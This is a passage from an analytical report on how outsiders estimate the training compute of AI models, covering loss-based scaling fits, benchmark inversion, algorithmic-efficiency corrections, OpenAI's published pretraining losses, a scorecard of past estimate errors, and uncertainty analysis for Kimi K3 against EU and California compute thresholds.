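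The usual way of fitting the formula also involves some arbitrary choices. A program starts from 4,500 combinations of constants, improves each one and keeps the best. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the limits and spacing of those starting points "entirely heuristic".

None of this undermines the paper's famous advice to increase parameters and tokens at the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice held up under various changes to the method. But working back to compute requires knowing the floor, which isn't necessary for balancing parameters and tokens.

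Using the fits also requires extrapolating far beyond the experiments. The largest models had about 16 billion parameters and the largest datasets had 500 billion tokens, so no run in the set can have used much more than 5 × 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used nearly 70 times that amount.

### The test text and the overtrained model

Loss depends on the text used to measure it and on the tokenizer. Motif Technologies reports that a token of English holds 4.70 bytes on average in OpenAI's o200k tokenizer and 5.68 in Motif 3's. Suppose two models predict English equally well per byte, and the one with OpenAI's tokenizer has a loss of 1.89 per token. The one with Motif 3's would have a loss of 2.28, because its tokens cover more text on average. An investigator who put both losses into the refit would conclude that one model had used over 30,000 times as much compute as the other.

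Developers also often choose a smaller model and far more text than the best combination of parameters and tokens, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. A dense model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens uses 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The refit predicts a loss of 2.02 for it, but a developer who chose the best combination could reach the same loss with 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The inversion would therefore give less than a fifth of the true compute. If the number of parameters is public, the investigator can avoid this error by putting that number into the original formula and solving for the number of tokens.

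### Starting from benchmark scores

Developers of closed models rarely publish losses, so outsiders usually have to start from benchmark scores. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied how scores relate to compute, using about 100 public models instead of training their own. They found that a few underlying abilities accounted for most of the differences in scores. Within a family of models, these abilities rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, but some families gained much more from the same compute than others. To estimate a model's compute from its scores, an investigator therefore needs to know how efficiently its family turns compute into ability, which requires other models from the same developer with known compute.

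The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a single scale for this purpose. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks and fits a logistic curve to each one:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (index − d)))

Here d is the index value at which a model would score 50%, and s is the steepness of the curve. Near 100%, a small change in score corresponds to a large change in ability. Going from 98% to 99% takes about 18 times as many index points as going from 50% to 51%. A score of 100% would imply infinite ability, so the calculation has to use a slightly lower score instead.

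Epoch AI has since rebuilt the index with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of probable values for each AI model's ability. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version has better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. But Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the results depend on the value that replaces a perfect score. On a logistic curve, a score of 99.9% implies an ability about 1.5 times as far above the midpoint as a score of 99% does. The choice matters most for the strongest models because they have the most perfect scores.

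Before the revision, Epoch AI's intervals were roughly two or three points either way, which is precise enough to be useful. If a family of models gained 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute (an invented figure), an error of 2.5 points would change the compute estimate by a factor of only 1.8. Most of the error in the compute estimate comes from assuming that compute produced the points.

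OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show that this assumption can fail badly. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that the models scored 127 and 149 on capability although their pretraining losses were roughly the same, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. With the invented slope, o3's 22-point lead would imply about 160 times as much compute. The similar losses suggest that almost none of the lead came from a larger pretraining run.

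The compute estimate also depends on the choice of benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on other measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks like this. An investigator who relied on WeirdML V2 would have inferred a much smaller increase in compute.

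### Better methods look like more compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Researchers describe this with effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date. A model's performance is at best a measure of effective compute, so the investigator has to divide by the efficiency gain to estimate the actual compute, and nobody knows that gain well.

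Rahman, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3). A later recalculation with updated data also put the yearly factor at about 3, but widened the range to between 1.5 and 64.

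That recalculation appears in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. When a new model is compared with one from two years earlier, the correction is a factor of 100 at the best guess and 4 to 2,500 across the interval.

The estimate also depends on which models it includes. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* drew trend lines through the models that had reached each capability level with the least compute so far, and got a rate of 16× to 60× per year. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that the result depended heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks much more efficient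 by comparison.

Experiments can avoid some of these problems, but so far only at a small scale. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of the public model designs and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and better model designs to using 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 per year. They compared the models on ten benchmarks instead of on loss, because each model's loss would have been lower on the kind of text it was trained on.

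The same methods may improve efficiency much more for a developer using a million times more compute. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the gain depends on scale like this, an investigator needs to know roughly how much compute a run used before choosing the correction for estimating it.

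OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Using the results of earlier GPT models, Epoch AI calculates that this amounts to a 2- to 5-fold gain in compute efficiency each year, or between about 40- and 4,000-fold over the five years between the two models. An estimate of gpt-oss-20b's training compute based on GPT-3's performance would therefore be too high by that factor.

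Some methods cause large errors on their own:

- **Distillation.** DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Working back from its performance would overstate its own training compute by a factor of thirty or more. The answer would be closer to the truth if the total included the teacher.
- **Sparse designs.** An investigator who judged DeepSeek-V3 by Llama 3 70B, the weaker dense model that took about twice V3's compute, would have estimated at least twice the true figure.
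- **Reinforcement learning.** One estimate in Epoch AI's survey is that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of ten times more compute on difficult science and mathematics tests.
- **Training on similar questions.** Developers can also raise scores by choosing data that resembles a benchmark. This costs little and may not make the model better at anything else.

The errors in the list all make the compute estimate too high, so a strong model is poor evidence that its developer used a lot of compute. Overtraining, the main exception, makes the estimate too low.

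### What K3's performance would have suggested

Kimi K3 is a useful test because the operation count already gives a fairly narrow range for its pretraining compute, 9.4 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Even if an investigator knew K2's compute, had a perfect curve relating K2-style training to performance, and measured K3's performance without error, the curve would only give K3's effective compute, which is the compute K2-style training would need to match K3's performance. By Moonshot's figure for scaling efficiency, that is 2.5 times the actual compute, or between 2.3 × 10²⁵ and 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the low end, the investigator would conclude that K3 used more than twice the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, when it actually used slightly less than the threshold.

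Dividing by 2.5 would fix this error, though it would be wrong in the operation count. But the correction relies on a figure that only Moonshot can check. If Moonshot exaggerated its efficiency, the corrected estimate would be too low, so a developer hiding a large run would have a reason to exaggerate.

If Moonshot fine-tuned K3 on Claude's answers, K3's benchmark scores may be higher than its compute would explain. A loss measured at the end of pretraining would avoid the effects of later fine-tuning, but it would still be affected by any Claude text in the pretraining data.

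Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind the leading models has the same uncertainty. If better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of ten each year, eight months of progress reduces it by a factor of 4.6. The 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year gives a range of 1.6 to 14. If Moonshot's methods were fully up to date, it could have matched the leaders' earlier models with about 7% to 60% of the compute they had used. If its methods were also eight months old, it would have needed the same amount. The leading US developers don't publish their compute, so even a correct figure for the delay can't be converted into FLOP.

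### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the losses of the company's base models, or models as they stand after pretraining. Outsiders had lacked this kind of data. Pachocki wanted developers to use the measure for shared safety standards, and acknowledged that publishing it would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

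The measure is log-perplexity, another name for loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token in a text, then averaging the results. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

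The Chinchilla formula can't convert these losses into compute, because all three are below its floor. OpenAI measured them on its own code, which is much more predictable than the general text behind the Chinchilla fits. An investigator would need the floor for OpenAI's code, and a small change in that number has a huge effect. The table assumes that the original exponent of −0.155 also applies to code, and shows how much effective compute it would take to get from 0.91 to 0.76:

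| Assumed floor | Increase over GPT-4's effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times |
| 0.4 | 9.5 times |
| 0.6 | 72 times |
| 0.65 | 260 times |

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, so he evidently thinks the floor is below that range. But this doesn't rule out any of the rows.

The record is more useful for showing when OpenAI's pretraining improved. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. This is strong evidence that GPT-5.2 was not so much better at most tasks because OpenAI had secretly completed a far larger pretraining run. GPT-4.5, released between the two, did have a noticeably lower loss.

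OpenAI also disclosed an unreleased model with a lower loss than any released one. The chart therefore shows that a hidden run took place, but not how many chips it used or how long it lasted.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A developer could use as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining without changing its base model's loss, so an estimate based on loss could miss half of the compute that counts towards a legal threshold.

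### More compute or better methods

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A Swedish news report gives METR's range for this speed-up as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted (Techkoll, 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*).

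Under the scaling law, steady growth in effective compute would reduce loss by less each year, because the model would be getting closer to the floor. That doesn't match this pattern, so OpenAI's compute, its methods or the measurement must have changed sharply in early 2026.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that an ordinary explanation should be the default. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, while its research continued and it gained access to more chips. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used the spare compute in one or more larger runs. There were five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2, enough for a run of three or four months. The explanation fits the dates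 well, but it involves more compute and better methods together, so it doesn't say how much each contributed.

We can't determine that from the losses either, because different combinations of better methods and more compute can produce the same loss. Suppose the true floor is 0.6, so that going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 took 72 times the effective compute. Suppose also that the two models were trained four years apart. If methods improved at the central rate found by Rahman and colleagues, they account for a factor of 64, and the newer model needed only 1.1 times GPT-4's actual compute. At the slow end of their interval, methods account for a factor of 11, and the newer model needed 6.6 times as much compute as GPT-4. At the fast end, it could have used less than a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

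Some of the change may also come from the measurement. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for it. If the new tokenizer put 3% more code into each token, a loss of 0.91 would rise by 0.027, more than a year's progress at the earlier rate, with no change in the model's ability. That could make progress before 2026 look slower than it was. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. OpenAI may also have put more code into its training data, which would lower the loss on code faster than on other text.

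According to Techkoll, METR found no matching acceleration in capability scores, either on the Epoch Capabilities Index or on its own index. In a follow-up note, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, such as a chain of reasoning. That skill raises benchmark scores, but base-model loss doesn't measure it.

The scores accelerated at other times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggests that both changes reflect the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning. If that is right, an investigator who estimated pretraining compute from scores would have inferred increases in 2024 and 2025 that didn't happen, and missed the change at OpenAI in 2026.

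Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different test data, so comparing their losses can't show which used more compute.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. If OpenAI had only added compute, the newer models would lie on the same curve as the older ones, and if it had found better methods, the newer models would fall below that curve.

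## How accurate past estimates proved

OpenAI's chart of losses leaves out training compute, so we can't use it to check outsiders' estimates of that compute. We can check a few other estimates because the developer later published a measurement or released the model. We score each one by dividing the estimate by the disclosed value, so 1 is exact, 2 is twice the disclosed value and 0.5 is half of it.

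### The 88-fold error

The largest documented error was in an estimate of carbon emissions, which outsiders calculate from chip-hours. Google had run an architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of model designs and keeps the best, to produce the Evolved Transformer, a more efficient version of the original transformer. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that the search had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO₂ equivalent. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, which made the earlier estimate about 88 times too high. The 2021 team included the researchers who had run the search.

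According to Google's original paper, the search ran for 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step trained Transformer (Big), the larger of two standard models. Eight of Nvidia's P100 chips took 84 hours to train that model for 300,000 steps, so at that rate the search would have taken them 274,120 hours. Strubell and colleagues multiplied that time by the chips' power draw, added 58% for cooling and other overheads, and converted the total to emissions using the US average for electricity.

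But Google had saved money by searching with a small stand-in, called a proxy task, and scaling up only the best designs. It had also used its own chips, called TPUs, in an efficient data centre.

| | Strubell and colleagues' assumption | What Google used | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Transformer (Big) | Transformer (Base) | 2.3 times |
| Tokens per batch | 32,768 | 4,096 | 8 times |
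| Chip | P100 | TPU v2, which does more work per watt | 3.3 times |
| Data-centre overhead | 58% | 10% | 1.4 times |
| Electricity | US average | Georgia | about 1 |

The model and the batch together account for a factor of 18.7. This was a mistake about how much computing took place, so it is the relevant error for an investigator interested in compute. The chip and the data centre account for the remaining factor of almost 5, which reflects a different situation more than a mistake, because Strubell and colleagues deliberately modelled P100s in an average US data centre.

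Their paper already contained a figure that could have exposed the problem. They calculated from the same Google paper that the search would take 32,623 hours on a single TPU, almost exactly the 32,633 that Google later gave. Their TPU and P100 figures together imply that a TPU does as much work in an hour as 67 P100s, although its peak speed is only 2.4 times as high. They left the TPU's emissions blank because its power draw was not public. If they had guessed 300 watts and kept their other assumptions, they would have got 6.7 tonnes, about twice the true figure.

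Later papers made a much bigger mistake with the same number, 284 tonnes. It was an estimate for the search, but a table in the 2019 paper listed the search under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", and some readers took the number to be the emissions from training a single Evolved Transformer. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, calculated that training the medium-sized version takes 120 TPU-hours, costs $40 and emits 2.4 kilograms, about 120,000 times less than 284 tonnes. By then more than 1,000 papers had cited the 2019 study for the emissions of AI models. An article in IEEE Spectrum used it to predict a model that would cost $100 billion to train and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

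### The scorecard

Strubell and colleagues also estimated the energy used in a single training run of Transformer (Big), and this estimate was too low. They assumed 189 watts per P100, including its share of the server, while Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts.

Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count for the same model was 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, close to the result from the rule of 6. Google's figure, based on the chips' measured speed, was 1.61 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 2.3 times as high. Epoch AI assumed 25,000 tokens per batch, while Patterson and colleagues give 32,768. That difference explains a factor of 1.3, but the remaining factor of 1.8 is unexplained.

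| Quantity | Estimate | Disclosed value | Score | Cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions of training one Evolved Transformer | 284 tonnes (later papers) | 2.4 kilograms | 120,000 | Counted the whole search as one training run |
| Emissions of the architecture search | 284 tonnes (Strubell and colleagues) | 3.2 tonnes | 88 | Wrong model, batch size, chip and data centre |
| Cost of R1's training beyond V3 | $1 million (Epoch AI) | $294,000 | 3.4 | Guessed the batch size and utilisation |
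| Emissions of training Meena, a Google chatbot | 164 tonnes (makers of the Green Algorithms calculator) | 96 tonnes | 1.7 | Not explained |
| Width of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage | 1,024 and 2,048 (Carlini and colleagues) | OpenAI confirmed both | 1.0 | None |
| Energy of training Transformer (Big) | 201 kWh (Strubell and colleagues) | 316 kWh | 0.64 | Power per chip too low |
| Kimi K3's active parameters | 65 billion (Nesov) | 104 billion | 0.63 | Underestimated the layers outside the experts |
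| Compute of Transformer (Big) | 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (Epoch AI) | 1.61 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.43 | Partly batch size |

Online calculators are reasonably accurate when given the right chips, hours and location. Patterson and colleagues compared estimates from two calculators with their own figures for several models. The ratios ranged from 0.53 to 1.64 for the ML Emissions Calculator and from 0.91 to 2.42 for Green Algorithms.

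Their paper gives the measured speed of five large models, so the hardware count can be tested too. The last column shows how far off an outsider would have been if they knew the number of chips and the training time but assumed 40% utilisation.

| Model | Peak speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | Measured speed | Utilisation | Score at an assumed 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard-600B | 123 | 48.0 | 39% | 1.03 |
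| T5 | 123 | 45.6 | 37% | 1.08 |
| Meena | 123 | 42.3 | 34% | 1.16 |
| Switch Transformer | 123 | 34.4 | 28% | 1.43 |
| GPT-3 | 125 | 24.6 | 20% | 2.03 |

All five estimates would have been too high, but none by much more than a factor of two. GPT-3's hardware utilization of 20% was well below the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs, so even a guess of 30% would have been 1.5 times too high.

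### GPT-4: a leak that OpenAI has not confirmed

The leaked figures for GPT-4 describe a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters, trained on 13 trillion tokens with 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By the rule of 6, this implies about 276 billion active parameters, or 15% of the total. Epoch AI's estimate is also about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the match is weak evidence for the leak. Epoch AI says it estimated GPT-4's hardware and training time from second-hand reporting, so the two figures may share sources.

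OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, hardware or training compute, more than three years after releasing the model. The losses that OpenAI released in November 2026 include GPT-4's, but no one can confirm the model's training compute from them.

A remark by Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, fits the leak. He said that the compute GPT-4.5 needed "was not available as part of one cluster", according to the notes in *GPT 4.5*. He was contrasting it with GPT-4, which suggests that one cluster was enough for GPT-4, and 25,000 A100s could have fit in one.

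If the leaked chip count and training time are right, the compute estimate must be roughly right too. Between 20,000 and 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at 30–50% utilisation would deliver 1.5 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At GPT-3's utilisation of 20%, the midpoints of the chip and day ranges would give about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The main uncertainty is therefore whether the leak was accurate, which only OpenAI can settle.

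### GPT-5: the trend that broke

Before GPT-5, OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model than for the one before. According to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. In September 2025, the month after GPT-5's release, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concluded that GPT-5 had very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year.

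Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which is 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. If GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, the extrapolation was at least 1.8 times too high using the top of that range, and at least 8 times too high using the bottom.

The trend broke because OpenAI found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until about September 2024, most developers had spent around 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training very effective. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using them could cut pretraining tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer could spend $22 million in total to match a model that had $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

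This explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments, each experiment costs more, and OpenAI needed suitable training data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had seen GPT-4.5's coding as "a big disaster" because a smaller Anthropic model was better at it.

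Epoch AI's conclusion was an estimate, but OpenAI's loss data later supported it. GPT-5.2, which came out after GPT-5, had a higher loss than GPT-4.5, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5's loss was about the same as GPT-4.5's. Better methods should have given the newer models a lower loss for the same compute, so a higher loss points to a smaller pretraining run. OpenAI's change of tokenizer with GPT-4o is unlikely to explain the difference, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 both came later. The data doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where GPT-5 could have made up the difference.

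The conclusion that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 also applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI thought that developing GPT-5 had probably taken more compute once experiments were included, and estimated that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 has since come out, and GPT-6.2's much lower loss is consistent with the prediction, but better methods could also have reduced the loss.

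### Epoch AI's confidence bands

According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, its database covers more than 3,700 models. Each record has one of three labels. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives the margins as a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 30 for "Speculative". The full documentation gives 31 for "Speculative" and describes all three as 90% confidence intervals, a definition Epoch AI adopted in June 2024, according to its *Changelog*.

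If the intervals are right, about one true value in ten should fall outside them. The changelog can't show whether this has happened, because it lists changes to the documentation and layout, not corrections to individual models. Epoch AI has revised at least one other estimate, its count of Nvidia's chip sales, to fit a disclosure.

The scorecard has only two Epoch AI estimates to test. Epoch's count for Transformer (Big) was off by a factor of 2.3, within the narrowest band. Its cost estimate for R1 was off by a factor of 3.4, within the "Likely" band, which would suit an estimate that used a guessed batch size. If the bands cover 90% of cases, both estimates would fall within them 81% of the time, but this would still happen 25% of the time if the bands cover only half of cases. Telling 90% coverage from 70% would take about 30 disclosures, with about three misses expected at 90% and nine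 at 70%.

Epoch AI's estimate of the compute behind R1's cost may have been wrong. If DeepSeek used the same small batches for R1-Zero as for its 32-billion-parameter model, the estimate was 127 times too high, which is outside even the "Speculative" band.

The "Speculative" band is the hardest to test, because it mostly applies to models whose developers disclose little. It is also very wide. For GPT-4, it runs from about 6 × 10²³ FLOP (twice GPT-3's compute) to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (more than the highest estimate for GPT-4.5).

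### Estimates that still have no answer

| Question | Estimate | Why it has no score |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips trained GPT-3, and for how long? | 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days | Patterson and colleagues took the chips from an Nvidia press release and calculated the days |
| How large was GPT-3.5-turbo? | 7, 20 or 175 billion parameters | OpenAI has not published its size |
| How much compute did GPT-4 use? | About 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The figures come from a leak |
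| How much did GPT-4.5 use? | 1.2–5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | OpenAI has not published the cluster size or duration |
| Did GPT-5 use less than GPT-4.5? | Very likely | The loss data supports this but gives no compute |
| Did GPT-6 use more than GPT-4.5? | Probably | Lower loss could come from better methods |
| How large was o1? | 200 billion or 3.5 trillion total parameters | OpenAI has not published its size |

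A guess can later be repeated as fact, as happened with GPT-3's chip count. In 2021, Patterson and colleagues wrote that Nvidia's press release "suggests" 10,000 chips, but in their 2022 paper they stated the number without qualification.

### Where the errors came from

Confusion about scope caused the largest error, the factor of 120,000. No standard multiplier can convert the compute for a final run into the compute for a whole project. Strubell and colleagues kept records for one of their own systems, which took 120 GPU-hours to train once and 239,942 to develop, 2,000 times as many. In a Google project that Patterson and colleagues cite, exploring designs took only about as much compute as the final training. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

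Outsiders who lack a number often substitute a similar one. This caused an error with the full-size model in the architecture search, and it can also cause errors with power. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power from the chips' maximum draw, plus allowances for the rest of the server and for the building. For a V100 in 2020, this gives about 610 watts, while GPT-3's training drew an average of 363 per chip. The formula is meant to give peak power, so it isn't wrong, but an investigator who used it to estimate the number of chips from GPT-3's average power would have undercounted them by about 40%.

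Trends had failed to continue before GPT-5. Forecasters in 2010 expected data centres worldwide to use 70% more energy by 2018. Energy use rose by only 6%, even though computing capacity grew by 550%, because the equipment became much more efficient.

Patterson and colleagues used that example to warn against extrapolation, then predicted that the total carbon footprint of AI training would level off and shrink during the 2020s if everyone adopted the best practices. The largest runs have since used far more energy. GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours to train, while the low estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 112,000 megawatt-hours, or 87 times as much, assuming 1.3 kilowatts per H100. One run can't refute a conditional forecast about a whole field, but cleaner electricity could hardly offset an increase that large.

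Counting a whole architecture search toward every model that uses its result makes each model's estimate far too high. Google's reuse of the Evolved Transformer in Meena saved about 48 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search had emitted. Leaving out reused work makes an estimate too low. The $294,000 that people took to be the full cost of R1 was about a twentieth of the total with V3 included.

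Some figures come from people with an interest in what they show. The chief executive of Cerebras was selling hardware for giant models when he relayed the 100-trillion-parameter figure for GPT-4. Google also had an interest, because its correction made its research look cleaner. Outsiders can check most of that correction, since the small model and batch size were in the original search paper, but they have to rely on Google's measurements for the power draw and overheads.

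### Which methods did best

Measuring the model directly worked best. Carlini and colleagues got the widths of Ada and Babbage exactly right, but providers have since made such measurements harder.

The hardware count came next, with errors of up to about a factor of two when the chips and training time were known. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because that avoids guessing utilisation. For Transformer (Big), though, the hardware count would have been more accurate. Eight P100s running for three and a half days at 40% utilisation give 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, only 14% above Google's figure. One small model isn't a strong reason to reverse that preference.

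Estimates that relied on guesses about a model's design or training method, such as those for K3 and R1, were off by factors of 1.6 and 3.4 respectively. Extrapolating from earlier GPT models got the direction of the change wrong, and the error was larger than either of these if GPT-4.5's compute was near the low end of its range.

The scorecard includes no estimates based on benchmark scores. Epoch AI makes such estimates by fitting a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models with known compute. It then uses the curves to find the compute that matches a new model's scores, and checks that the results hold when it leaves out some benchmarks. This check shows whether the benchmarks give consistent estimates, but those estimates could all be wrong if the new model's developer has better training methods. For leading models from 2024, Epoch AI tried to reduce this risk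 by fitting the curves only to models about as efficient as Llama 3 or better.

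## Combining the checks into a verdict

Outside estimates have often been off by a factor of two even with good information, so one check is rarely enough to settle a claim. An investigator who combines several checks needs to know how uncertain the combined result is.

### Giving every input a range

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 30–50% utilisation, that gives between 9.2 × 10²⁵ and 7.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a 7.6-fold range. The true value is unlikely to be near either end, because all three inputs would have to be extreme in the same direction.

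A simulation allows for this. The investigator gives each input a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. A computer then picks a random value for each input, multiplies these values and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 90% of the answers is the range for the result. Suppose the three GPT-4.5 ranges are 90% ranges, with independent errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The result then runs from 1.4 to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the top is only 3.4 times the bottom.

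A simulation of this kind can produce an unreasonable total even when each input looks reasonable. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used one to make a forecast from six inputs, including the cost and length of the largest training run. Together, the projected training runs would have needed an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030, so Epoch AI lowered its assumption about spending.

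### Checks that share an assumption

Two checks that rely on the same uncertain number partly repeat each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim has a 50% chance of being true and passes three checks, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the checks are independent, the ratios multiply to 27 and the probability rises to 96%. If all three depend on one token count from the developer, a claim that passes the first will almost certainly pass the others. The combined ratio is then close to 3, and the probability rises only to about 75%.

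For example, the checks on V3's utilisation, its comparison with Llama 3.1 and its cost in dollars all use DeepSeek's stated chip-hours, so an investigator should count them as a single test of those hours.

Outside estimates can share an assumption too. Before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters, and Vladimir Nesov guessed 65 billion. Nesov started from the same 50 billion figure, so both estimates were too low for the same reason, and they aren't independent evidence for a fairly small model.

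In a simulation, the investigator can handle a shared input by drawing its value once per trial and using that value in every check that depends on it.

### Did Kimi K3 pass the legal thresholds?

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office after its model meets the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it.

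By the rule of 6, K3 would pass the EU's threshold at 16 trillion pretraining tokens and California's at 160 trillion. Moonshot has not published the token count, so the simulation needs a range for it:

| Input | 90% range | Share of the uncertainty in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 104.1–104.2 billion | Almost none |
| Pretraining tokens | 15–50 trillion | 97% |
| Multiplier for operations the rule of 6 leaves out | 1.02–1.25 | 3% |

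The first range is narrow because Rots confirmed Moonshot's figure. The token range is a judgement. It starts near the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot used for K2 and leaves a 5% chance of a smaller dataset, such as the 12.5 trillion that Motif Technologies used for Motif 3. It extends past 40 trillion because Moonshot could have added synthetic text.

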